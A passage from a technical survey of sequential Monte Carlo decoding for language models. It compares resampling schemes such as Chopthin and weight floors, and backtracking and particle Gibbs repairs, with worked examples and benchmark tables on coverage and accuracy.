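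With a ramp, a text may finish before the exponent reaches its final value. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps updating the weight of finished texts until the ramp ends. Suppose a text with probability $e^{-20}$ finishes when the exponent is 1.5, and the final exponent is 2. Without the update, its weight would be too large by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

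### Drawing the survivors

Multinomial resampling adds more randomness than necessary, because it fills each of the $N$ places independently. Three common alternatives reduce it:

- **Residual resampling** first gives each particle the whole number of copies in $NW_i$, so a particle with $NW_i = 1.8$ gets one guaranteed copy. It then fills the remaining places at random, in proportion to the fractions left over.
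- **Stratified resampling** lays the weights end to end on a line of length 1, cuts the line into $N$ equal intervals, and picks a random point in each. A particle gets one copy for every point that lands on its stretch of the line.
- **Systematic resampling** uses the same line but draws only one random number, which sets the position of $N$ evenly spaced points.

With equal weights, all three keep every particle.

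If the algorithm resamples in the A/B example despite the ESS of 4.9, each A particle gets an average of 1.8 copies and each B particle 0.2. For stratified and systematic resampling, the result depends on the order of the particles. The table compares two orders, one with the four B particles together at the end and one with A and B alternating. It also gives B's average share of the weight after the accurate score arrives, which should be 0.67.

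| Scheme | Chance of losing B, together | Chance of losing B, alternating | B's later share, together | B's later share, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Residual | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stratified | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Systematic | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Systematic resampling does well when the B particles are next to each other in the list. Together they cover a stretch of length 0.1, and the points are 0.125 apart, so a point lands on the stretch 80% of the time. When the particles alternate, the spacing of the points matches the pattern of the list, so either all four B particles get a point, which happens 20% of the time, or none does. Adding more particles in the same alternating order leaves the chance of losing B at 80%.

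Such an unfavorable order is unlikely in practice, and shuffling the particles first breaks the pattern. Implementations also tend to place copies of the same particle next to each other, so particles with a shared ancestor stay close together.

All four schemes leave the target unchanged because the total weight of a particle's copies equals, on average, the particle's own weight. Beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, lacks this property.

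### Keeping some weights unequal

The four schemes all give every survivor the same weight, so a particle that deserves a fifth of a place has to receive either a whole place or none. Chopthin, which the statisticians Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau published in 2016, instead lets the returned weights differ by up to a chosen factor $\eta$. It computes a threshold $a$ from the current weights and gives a particle of weight $W$ the following number of copies on average:

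$$h(W) = \begin{cases} W/a & \text{if } W < a,\\ 1 & \text{if } a \le W < \eta a/2,\\ 2W/(\eta a) & \text{if } W \ge \eta a/2.\end{cases}$$

The threshold is the value of $a$ for which these averages add up to $N$. A light particle is either dropped or kept with its weight raised to $a$. Particles of medium weight normally pass through unchanged, and heavy ones split their weight among their copies. Small corrections keep the total weight and the number of particles constant.

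Ahmadi and colleagues show that a light particle is never more likely to disappear under Chopthin than under systematic resampling. They set $\eta = 3+\sqrt8 \approx 5.8$, which makes the earlier lower bound on the ESS exactly $N/2$. Resampling therefore can't leave the weights uneven enough to trigger another round immediately.

In the A/B example, the threshold is 0.051. Each B particle gets 0.49 copies on average, up from 0.2 under the other schemes. Chopthin draws the light particles in a single systematic pass, so at least one B always survives, and usually two do. They return with lower weights than the A particles, which offsets their higher survival rate. After the accurate score, B's average share is 0.66, almost exactly the correct value.

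This result depends on the unequal weights. If the algorithm used the same numbers of copies but reset all the weights to be equal, resampling would raise B's share of the weight from 10% to about 24%.

### Chopthin and a weight floor in diffusion models

Chopthin helps less when the weights differ enormously, because a particle with a millionth of the largest weight will still almost certainly disappear. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi et al., October 2026) therefore adds a weight floor. At each block boundary, the algorithm raises any weight below $1/N$ of the largest to that level, then resamples with Chopthin if the ESS is too low.

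They tested the method on two diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, with 16 particles and texts of 256 tokens in eight blocks. The baseline used multinomial resampling, and both methods resampled when the ESS was below 8. Besides accuracy, they measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 particles was correct.

One experiment separated the floor's effect from the resampling scheme's. It ran LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, with weights based on the decoder's confidence.

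| Resampling scheme | Surviving lineages | Distinct outputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling preserved one more lineage than multinomial resampling but didn't improve coverage. The floor helped with every scheme. Chopthin with the floor did best, but systematic resampling with the floor came within 0.6 points, or about eight problems.

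On Dream-7B, most of the improvement came from the floor. On GSM8K, only 1.1 lineages survived under either multinomial resampling or Chopthin alone. Adding the floor to Chopthin raised the number of surviving lineages to 4.4 and coverage from 77.3% to 89.9%.

The main experiments compared multinomial resampling with the full method in twelve settings. After generation, a separate reward model chose the final answer from the 16 particles. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks accuracy changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

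| Source of weights | Benchmark | LLaDA-1.5: coverage | LLaDA-1.5: accuracy | Dream-7B: coverage | Dream-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's confidence | MATH-500 | +9.4 | +3.4* | +14.6 | +5.0* |
| Decoder's confidence | GSM8K | +3.4 | +2.4* | +11.4 | +8.5* |
| Decoder's confidence | HumanEval (code) | +9.8 | +7.9* | +25.6 | +18.3* |
| Decoder's confidence | MBPP (code) | +3.1 | +0.8 | +8.5 | +2.3 |
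| Process reward model | MATH-500 | +5.0 | +1.2 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Process reward model | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +0.9 |

Coverage rose in all twelve settings and accuracy in eleven, with almost no extra computing time. But six of the intervals for the change in accuracy include zero, including all four with a process reward model. In those four settings, which use the same kind of weights as most reward-guided decoders, coverage improved without a clear gain in accuracy.

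The rule for choosing the final answer affects how much of the extra coverage becomes accuracy. Ahmadi and colleagues applied four rules to the same saved outputs. The choice of rule made a large difference for Dream-7B on GSM8K when the weights came from the decoder's confidence.

| Rule for the final answer | Multinomial | Chopthin with floor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 77.6% | 70.6% |
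| Majority of particles | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| Majority of distinct outputs | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward model's choice | 78.2% | 86.7% |
| Coverage | 78.5% | 89.9% |

Under multinomial resampling, a run ended with only 1.2 distinct outputs on average, so all four rules for choosing the final answer were about equally accurate. More varied outputs gave good rules more correct answers to find, but also made it easier for poor rules to choose a wrong one. None of the rules samples an output in proportion to its weight, so the accuracy results don't measure how faithfully each resampling method samples from the target distribution.

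The floor moves the output away from that target. Suppose a prefix loses a factor of 100 against the best one in every block. After eight blocks its weight should be $10^{-16}$ of the largest, but if it survives, the floor raises it back to 1/16 at each boundary. In the LLaDA runs on GSM8K, an average of 24% of particles were at the floor, and together they held 5.7% of the weight, out of a theoretical maximum of 48%. A developer could avoid the bias by using the raised weights only to choose survivors and then dividing out the increase, but the published method keeps the raised weights.

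On MATH-500 with LLaDA-1.5, raising the floor further, to 1/8 of the largest weight, improved accuracy again. Accuracy improved as low weights had less influence, which suggests that those weights were a poor guide to correctness. A comparison with 16 independent samples, which keep every lineage by never resampling, would be useful, but neither the main comparison nor the test of separate components includes them.

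Ahmadi and colleagues also found that, in the LLaDA runs with Chopthin and the floor, 87% of correctly answered GSM8K problems had at least one correct lineage that multinomial resampling would have had a more than 50% chance of deleting at some point. This figure exaggerates the danger because it uses the most endangered correct lineage at its worst moment. On an easy problem with ten correct lineages, losing one usually doesn't change the answer.

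One experiment tested whether the coverage gain depends on a suitable reward by guiding LLaDA's code generation with a reward model trained for mathematics. Coverage still rose by 4.3 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on MBPP, but accuracy fell on both when the final program was chosen by the decoder's confidence.

### Chopthin in ordinary language models

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, published a month earlier, tests Chopthin without the floor on models that generate text from left to right. It compares Chopthin with systematic resampling, a stronger baseline than the multinomial resampling used in most of the diffusion experiments. The tests cover three Qwen models and five benchmarks, with 32 particles, $\alpha = 2$ and an $N/2$ threshold.

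For each problem, both versions started with the same random numbers, so they generated identical tokens until their resampling choices first differed. This removes some of the noise from the comparison, although the runs still diverge by chance after that point.

Chopthin raised coverage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. When the algorithm drew the final text by weight, as sampling from the target requires, Chopthin raised accuracy in seven combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two.

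The full method replaces this draw with a vote. It merges identical texts, groups equivalent answers, and returns the answer with the most distinct texts supporting it. It matched or beat systematic resampling with a weighted draw in 14 of 15 combinations, but this comparison changes both the resampling scheme and how the final answer is chosen. Averaged over all 15, switching to the vote while keeping systematic resampling added 1.6 points, and replacing systematic resampling with Chopthin added another 0.9. Many of the individual differences are tiny. On the 90 AIME problems, for example, a gain of 1.1 points is one extra correct answer.

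Ahmadi and colleagues also tested how much the unequal weights matter, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. A version that made the same numbers of copies but reset all the weights ended with as many distinct texts as Chopthin, 15.2 out of 32, compared with 13.0 for systematic resampling. Keeping the unequal weights added 1.2 points of coverage (six problems) and 0.8 points of accuracy (four problems). Correct weights clearly help in theory, but this test is too small to confirm the benefit.

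For Qwen3-4B, the target may matter more than the resampling scheme. A single ordinary answer was more accurate than systematic resampling with a weighted draw on four of the five benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA, the single answer scored 39.9% and systematic resampling scored 29.8%. A scheme that follows the power target more closely can't be expected to fix this, because the target itself may favor the wrong answers.

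In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues also found that the resampling scheme had only a limited effect in power sampling. Their method uses more particles on harder problems and reached 80.6% on MATH500. Runs whose ESS fell very low at any point were much more likely to fail. Hard problems may cause both the low ESS and the failures, as with the earlier correlation between ESS and accuracy. Even so, a very low ESS could be a practical signal to rerun a problem with more particles.

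## Can lookahead, backtracking or extra sampling moves undo an early commitment?

A better resampling schedule makes it less likely that a good prefix disappears, but ordinary SMC can't recover a lost prefix because it only extends the ones it still has. Some repairs are meant to prevent the loss with better scores, while others return to earlier prefixes or rewrite existing text. The table compares their standard forms, but several published versions differ.

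| Repair | Can a lost prefix return? | Does it preserve the tilted target? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a better twist | No | Yes | Training before generation |
| Resample on a forecast | No | Only if later weights divide out the forecast | Trial continuations at resampling events |
| Delete tokens at random | Yes | Yes, with a fixed number of moves | At least about $T^2$ moves, one after another |
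| Keep old prefixes in a pool | Yes, while they stay in the pool | No, it has a different target | Recomputing stored work for old prefixes |
| Rewrite the last block | Only within that block | Yes | A new block for every attempt |
| Repeat the run around one finished text | Yes, if the model writes it again | Yes | Several full runs, one after another |

### Training a better twist

The usual way to train a twist is regression on sampled continuations. The base model finishes many prefixes, and a network learns to predict the final potential by minimising the average of

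$$\big(\psi_t(x_{1:t}) - \phi(x_{1:T})\big)^2.$$

The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome, so unlimited data and a flexible enough network would give the optimal twist. Rohatgi and colleagues note that in practice there may be too few samples, training may stop short of the best fit, or the network may be unable to represent the right function.

Squared error also gives little weight to errors on prefixes with low values. Suppose two prefixes have true values of 0.001 and 0.002, and the network gives both 0.0015. It misses a twofold difference, yet each squared error is 400 times smaller than the error from scoring a prefix at 0.51 instead of 0.50. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to sample well from a small absolute error alone. A small relative error, averaged over prefixes from the base model, is not enough either, because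 the tilted target may favor prefixes that the base model rarely generates.

Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, compares two sets of prefixes instead. Let $\pi_t$ be the distribution proportional to $p_0\,\psi_t$. The method minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_t)$ over prefixes at every step, and following the gradient changes the twist in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t(x_{1:t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t(x_{1:t})\big].$$

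Training raises the scores of prefixes from the tilted target and lowers the scores of prefixes from the current twisted distribution. In the earlier example, B's share of the population should be 2/3 but is only 0.1 under the twist. The update to B's log-score is therefore positive and proportional to $0.67 - 0.1 = 0.57$, and A's log-score falls by the same amount. Both updates are zero when the shares are right.

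This objective depends only on the relative scores at each step, which are all that SMC uses. It also heavily penalises a twist that underrates prefixes common in the target. However, it needs samples from $\sigma$, which the twist is supposed to help produce. A developer can approximate them by running SMC with the current twist, but if those runs have lost the B prefixes, there are no examples to raise B's score. The next twist may then learn the same early commitment.

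A few samples can also dominate the training data. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* alternates between running SMC and training the next twist on the weighted results. It raises each trajectory's weight to a power $\tau$ between 0 and 1, chosen so that the training target stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampling distribution. With eight trajectories, one of weight 100 and seven of weight 1, the ESS is 1.1. At $\tau = 1/2$, the large weight becomes 10 and the ESS rises to 2.7. The tempering applies only to training, so the full weights can still correct the samples when the twist is used.

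The experiments used diffusion models for text and images. On text, the method reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for SMC without a learned twist, where lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to a separate language model. Its score for grammatical acceptability was also higher (0.73 versus 0.39), but its reward included this score and the baseline's did not. Its texts were less varied, with a lower share of distinct three-word sequences (0.83 versus 0.89). Both methods used 48 trajectories in total, but this comparison doesn't count the time spent training the network.

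### Resampling on a forecast

The auxiliary particle filter keeps the existing twist but looks further ahead before it resamples. It works as follows:

1. Compute a forecast $f$ of each particle's future value, multiply its weight by $f$, and resample on the product.
2. Give each survivor a weight of $1/f$ to cancel the forecast.
3. Extend and weight the particles as usual.

A good forecast removes particles that are about to fail and keeps those about to improve, but an overconfident one removes good particles. A good prefix that survives a low forecast gets a large weight, $1/f$, to compensate, but as with a bad twist, this can't help if no copy survives.

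*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* derives a condition for when a forecast helps. Let $q$ be the distribution of the particles before selection, and let $r$ be a prefix's correct share divided by its share under $q$. After selection on $f$, the chi-square error satisfies

$$1+\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_q[f]\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{r^2}{f}\right].$$

Without a forecast, the right-hand side is $\mathbb{E}_q[r^2]$. The forecast reduces the error exactly when $f$ and $r^2/f$ have positive covariance. A forecast proportional to $r$ reduces the error to zero.

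This gives a simple limit on overconfidence. If the forecast is $r^c$, the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}_q[r^c]\,\mathbb{E}_q[r^{2-c}]$, which has the same value at $c=0$ and $c=2$. A forecast that ranks every prefix correctly but squares all the ratios is thus no better than no forecast, and any stronger exaggeration makes matters worse. For equal numbers of A and B prefixes, with correct shares of 1/3 and 2/3, the errors are:

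| Forecast | B's forecast relative to A's | Chi-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11 |
| Exact ($c=1$) | 2 | 0 |
| $c=2$ | 4 | 0.11 |
| $c=3$ | 8 | 0.50 |
| $c=4$ | 16 | 1.36 |

The paper's method applies forecasts to power sampling. It estimates the missing quantity, the total of $p_0^\alpha$ over all possible continuations, from two short trial continuations per particle at selected resampling events. It then raises the forecast to the power 1/2 as a hedge, so in the simple setting above a forecast becomes harmful only beyond $c=4$. A version that needs less computation replaces the trial continuations with a small network trained to predict their result from the language model's internal state.

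The paper acknowledges that selecting particles by these forecasts without a further correction does not preserve the target distribution. The printed algorithm omits this correction: it sets all weights equal after resampling instead of dividing out the forecast. Look-ahead modulation, described earlier, also lacks this correction.

The tests covered three 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, with up to 32 particles. Trial continuations raised accuracy over the same method without forecasts in six of nine combinations, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. The largest gain was on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 32.3% to 42.9%. The trained network did better than no forecast in eight of nine combinations, but some of its gains were smaller, and it reached only 38.9% on GPQA with the same model. Each result comes from a single run. The network may improve accuracy more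 consistently because it averages over many training examples, whereas two short continuations give a noisy forecast.

### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues developed the backtracking method mentioned earlier, called VGB, to tolerate errors in the twist. It keeps one prefix and moves a single token forwards or backwards at a time. From the prefix $x_{1:t}$, it does the following:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix.
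2. Otherwise, give the deletion of the last token a weight of $\psi_t(x_{1:t})$, and give each possible next token a weight of $p_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1})$.
3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

The empty prefix has no token to delete, and the only move from a complete text is to delete its last token. The score of a complete text is its true potential $\phi$.

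The weights of all the possible next tokens add up to the normaliser $C_{t+1}(x_{1:t})$ from local tilting. When the method moves, it therefore deletes with probability

$$\frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_t(x_{1:t}) + C_{t+1}(x_{1:t})}.$$

Deletion becomes more likely if the possible next steps look worse than the current score implied. In the earlier story, if the allowed endings after "hamburg" have a total probability of 0.001 and every permitted prefix has a score of 1, then 99.9% of the method's moves from "hamburg" are deletions, whereas local tilting has to continue from there.

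Why do the complete texts come out in the right proportions even if the twist is wrong? Suppose the method visits each unfinished prefix in proportion to

$$p_0(x_{1:t})\,\big(\psi_t(x_{1:t}) + C_{t+1}(x_{1:t})\big).$$

Multiplying this by the probability of adding a particular token cancels the bracket and leaves $p_0(x_{1:t+1})\,\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1})$. The method deletes that token from the longer prefix at the same rate. Each forward move is therefore as frequent as its reverse, so these proportions persist once the method reaches them. A complete text has no next tokens, so its proportion is $p_0(x)\,\phi(x)$, as under the tilted target. Errors in the twist change how often the method visits unfinished prefixes and how quickly it reaches these proportions, but they don't change the proportions of complete texts.

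The A and B example illustrates this if we treat it as a two-step text. The first step writes A or B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second either passes the test or fails. The method starts with A 90% of the time. At A, deletion has a weight of 0.9 and a passing ending has 0.2, so the method deletes 82% of the time. At B, deletion has a weight of 0.1 and a passing ending has 0.4, so it deletes 20% of the time. In the long run, it visits complete B texts twice as often as complete A texts, which is the correct ratio.

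To get this result, the method has to run for a fixed number of steps and start again if it ends at an unfinished prefix. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues instead stopped at the first complete text to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias the output. In the example, the first complete text is a B text 33% of the time, which is much better than the 10% under local tilting but only half of the correct 67%.

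#### Running time

Suppose that every score is within a factor $\kappa$ of the optimal twist and the final potential is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a total variation distance of $\delta$ requires on the order of

$$T^2\,\kappa^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

steps, up to further logarithmic factors. At the end of these steps, the method is at a complete text with a probability of at least $1/(8\kappa T)$, so it may need about $T$ attempts, for a total of order $T^3$. Making the method stay longer at complete texts reduces this to $T^2$.

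The factor of $T^2$ arises even with a perfect twist, because then $C_{t+1} = \psi_t$, so forward and backward moves are equally likely and the prefix grows and shrinks at random. First reaching the end of a 100-token text takes 10,000 moves on average, compared with 100 for local tilting, which is exact when the twist is perfect. A program can reuse stored results when the method returns to a prefix, but the moves still have to happen one after another. The accept-or-restart version of SMC described earlier also does work of order $T^2$, but it can do much of that work in parallel across particles.

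A uniform bound on the twist's error is a strong assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues also give a guarantee that assumes only a bound on the average of $\psi_t/\psi^*_t$ and of its inverse over prefixes from the tilted target. It doesn't require the true final potential, but the number of steps grows as $T^5\kappa^6/\delta^4$. It also only ensures that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target's texts, the method's probability is at most $48T\kappa^2/\delta$ times too small. With $T=100$, $\kappa=1.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, a text could be 58,000 times too rare, so most good texts are guaranteed to remain possible but not to appear at the right rate.

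#### Tests on brackets, code and stories

The bracket task used a small language model trained on balanced sequences of round and square brackets, 32 symbols long. Round brackets were uncommon in training, so the model often failed to complete a prefix of only round brackets. For one such prefix of 16 symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a twist on 10,000 sampled completions. They compared VGB with two methods that choose among blocks of text, using budgets of up to 32 candidate blocks to roughly match VGB's number of model calls. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

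On 12 other unusual prefixes, VGB came closer to the target than local tilting once the twist had trained for a few epochs. It also needed fewer calls than generating whole texts and discarding the failures. The results for the code tests described earlier were more mixed.

Backtracking can help even without a trained twist. For the stories without an "e", Rohatgi and colleagues multiplied the 0/1 score by $a^{T-t}$, where $a<1$ is roughly the chance that the next token is allowed. This balances forward and backward moves at a typical prefix. Over a wide range of $a$, a language model judged the resulting stories more coherent than those from local tilting, and another model gave them higher probability.

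### Keeping old prefixes available

Deleting one token at a time is a slow way to return to an early prefix. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) keep old prefixes in a pool so that the algorithm can jump straight back to one. Each round adds only $N$ new prefixes to the pool.

Keeping older prefixes in the pool does not undo an early commitment if the algorithm always extends the highest-scoring ones. The prefixes it chose over an older one scored at least as high and are still in the pool, so they and their extensions continue to block it. Subpool Selection avoids this by ranking only a random part of the pool, whose size depends on the average score. If the pool has 40 prefixes with an average score of 0.6, and the algorithm extends eight per round, it picks 24 prefixes at random and extends the best eight of those. The prefix ranked twelfth in the whole pool then has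 a 46% chance of being extended, compared with zero if the algorithm ranks the entire pool.

The SMC version, Power Backtrack SMC, draws the next parents at random from the whole pool. It corrects the weights to account for the mix of new members and those left over from earlier rounds. It also resamples the old prefixes it retains, so it can lose them too. With $N=8$, a prefix with 1% of the weight has an 8% chance of surviving one ordinary resampling step. In the fifth round of this method, the retained set has 40 places, so the chance is 33%.

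Tran and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows, the weighted pool converges to a distribution over prefixes of all lengths, proportional to the base probability times a power of the reward model's score. This distribution differs from the tilted target because it includes unfinished texts and uses the reward model's score in place of the true final potential. The method can therefore undo a bad selection, but if the reward model scores wrong solutions too highly, the limiting distribution also gives them too much weight.

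The fairest test compares SMC with and without the pool at nearly the same number of generated tokens. The table gives averages over four math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | New prefixes per round | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMC with powered scores | 16 | 17,358 | 51.1% |
| The same with a pool | 8 | 17,266 | 53.8% |
| Highest scores in the whole pool | 8 | 18,497 | 51.6% |
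| Subpool Selection | 8 | 16,314 | 54.7% |

The pool improved SMC on all four benchmarks, and random subpools did better than ranking the whole pool on all four. On AIME 2024, however, SMC's gain of 3.3 points is one problem out of 30, and the best of 32 independent solutions scored 20.7%, slightly better than either new method. The token counts also leave out the work of reprocessing old prefixes, which the system stores as text to save memory and has to process again before extending. In a separate test on MATH500, both methods still had a better trade-off between accuracy and running time than the alternatives.

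### Rewriting the last block

Resampling can leave a population of identical copies. Metropolis–Hastings rejuvenation tries to make them different again by proposing changes to each copy. In general, it replaces a prefix $x$ with a proposed prefix $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma(x')\,Q(x\mid x')}{\gamma(x)\,Q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the current intermediate target and $Q$ is the probability of proposing one prefix from the other. If the base model rewrites the last block and $\gamma = p_0\,\psi$, the base probabilities cancel and the ratio is simply $\psi(x')/\psi(x)$. The algorithm always accepts a higher-scoring block, and accepts one with half the score half of the time. Occasional moves to lower scores are necessary to preserve the intermediate target.

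*Sampling for Quality* adds extra sampling moves to SMC with 16 particles. After each resampling event, it tries to rewrite the last block of every duplicate whose reward is below a threshold. In each of two attempts, it generates a new block, then estimates the future value of the old and new versions by running two trial continuations of each. Even if each continuation is only one block long, one attempt requires generating five blocks.

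The method never changes anything before the last block, so it can't recover a lineage that disappeared earlier. How much this matters depends on the block length, which is 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, single solutions to MATH500 problems from a closely related model averaged 584 tokens, so rewriting the first 512-token block of such a solution means rewriting most of it.

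The published version doesn't preserve a single target, because its SMC weights correspond to sampling at a lower temperature with rewards, while its acceptance rule corresponds to power sampling with rewards, which is a different distribution, as shown earlier. Rewriting only low-reward particles adds another bias. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two versions of a block, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The lower-scoring version should make up a third of the population. If only that version can change, half of its copies switch to the better one at each attempt and none switch back, so its share falls to about 8% after two attempts.

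For finding correct answers, the combination worked well. The baseline used the same rewards and number of particles, but no lookahead or rewriting.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

The methods compared at 16 particles did not use the same amount of computation. In a separate test on 82 HumanEval problems, though, plain reward-guided SMC stopped improving at 73%, while the new method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. But lookahead and rewriting were always used together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from undoing early choices.

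### Repeating the run around a finished text

Particle Gibbs revises complete texts by repeating the whole SMC run. It keeps one finished text from the previous run as a reference and generates $N-1$ new particles alongside it. Resampling can copy the reference but never remove it. At the end, the algorithm picks one of the $N$ texts by weight as the next reference. As *A Linear-Time Particle Gibbs Sampler for Infinite Hidden Markov Models* (2015) explains, holding one particle to a fixed path in this way leaves the target distribution unchanged. Many repeated runs bring the output closer to the target, even if each run has only a few particles.

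*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this to diffusion language models. Its convergence theorem requires at least two particles and exact intermediate rewards, and holds as the number of runs goes to infinity. As printed, however, the algorithm uses the final reward twice, first to resample the finished texts and then to draw the next reference, which makes the tilt stronger than intended. Drawing the reference with equal probabilities after the last resampling would avoid the problem.

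Each run starts from the beginning, so a lost opening can return, but lineage loss makes this less likely than it seems. Dang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with eight particles and 16 blocks, resampling after each block. If all the weights are equal, the final text descends from a different first block than the reference only if its lineage avoids the reference at the final draw and at all 15 earlier resampling events. This happens with probability $(7/8)^{16}$, or about 12%. Over four runs, the chance of replacing the opening at least once is about 40%. A much better new opening would be more likely to replace the old one, but only if its early scores reflect its advantage.

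Dang and colleagues report that the ESS at the end of each run rises towards its maximum over successive runs, which they interpret as convergence. Many near-copies of the reference would also raise the ESS.

On GSM8K, two runs of eight particles reached 93.3% accuracy, against 92.3% for a single SMC run with 16. A second version starts with one greedy answer and does more runs only while the reward is below a threshold. It reached 90.1% with an average of 2.9 particles, whereas SMC needed four for 88.6%. Much of this saving may come from using little computation on easy problems. Stopping at a high reward also changes the target distribution.

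With few particles and only one run, the reference takes up a place that could have held a new text. In a test of generating grammatically acceptable sentences, a version with four particles succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 48% for ordinary SMC. With 64 particles, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary SMC.

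## Does keeping more lineages alive give better outputs?

Most of the repairs above use extra computation to keep or restore prefixes that resampling would otherwise lose. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the outputs are for. Someone who needs a single correct answer may even benefit when all the particles end up sharing one good prefix.

### When one correct answer is enough

Suppose the base model opens a solution correctly 10% of the time and completes a correct opening successfully half the time, so an independent attempt succeeds 5% of the time. A guided method could instead write $N$ openings, keep only the one with the highest score, and continue it $N$ times. Suppose it picks a correct opening 90% of the time when there is at least one. Coverage again means that at least one of the $N$ solutions is correct.

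| $N$ | Coverage, independent | Coverage, one opening | Random solution correct, independent | Random solution correct, one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 51% | 5% | 26% |
| 32 | 81% | 87% | 5% | 43% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 90% | 5% | 45% |

Keeping a single lineage makes a randomly chosen solution far more accurate at every budget, and it improves coverage at small budgets. But coverage cannot exceed 90%, because the method cannot recover from a wrong opening.

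Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-$N$ on real mathematics problems. They used a Qwen2.5 language model with about one billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, with 32 particles for SMC and 32 independent samples for best-of-$N$. Both methods returned the finished solution with the highest reward-model score. Earlier comparisons had mostly reported benchmark averages, which could hide many problems on which SMC does worse, so Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times on every problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-$N$ on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

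With 100 runs, the difference between the methods on a single problem has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so some of the exceptions and some of the wins may be noise. The methods also used unequal amounts of compute. On MATH500, SMC scored every particle after each block of at most 64 tokens, so a solution of the maximum length was scored at least 32 times, while best-of-$N$ needs only one score per solution. Since calls to the reward model were the main use of compute, best-of-$N$ could have drawn many more samples for the same amount.

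Their second experiment bears more directly on concentration. For ten MATH500 problems, they made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter and estimated the chi-square error of the intermediate targets. Sharper scores often moved these targets further from the correct ones but also raised accuracy. They suspect that sharp scores remove incorrect partial solutions more effectively, but may also remove some kinds of correct ones. If they are right, predicting accuracy would require a theory of whether the method reaches some part of the target, rather than how closely it matches the whole.

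For example, say the base model writes prefix P 10% of the time, Q 20% and R 70%. It completes P correctly with probability 0.8, Q with probability 0.4 and R never, so P and Q should each make up half of the population. The reward model scores them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so R's score is too high. The table shows the result of one resampling step if these scores are raised to a power.

| Power | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of R | Chi-square error | Random solution correct |
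|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 47% | 0.9 | 32% |
| 4 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 1.6 | 74% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 32 | 80% |

Accuracy rises because R disappears. The chi-square error rises because Q nearly disappears too, along with half of the correct solutions. These results depend on the ranking being right. If R scored 0.9, raising the power from 1 to 8 would reduce accuracy from 12% to 4%.

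The experiment varied the scores within each problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern, though they could explain the earlier correlations between ESS and accuracy. But it covered only ten problems, too few to tell how often sharper scores help. It also measured accuracy as the chance that a random final particle is correct, so variety in the rest of the population couldn't raise it. Since the correct answer isn't available during generation, sharper scores presumably also strengthened the weights on finished solutions. Some of the gain may come from that stronger final weighting, which doesn't require losing any lineages early.

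### Guided search at large budgets

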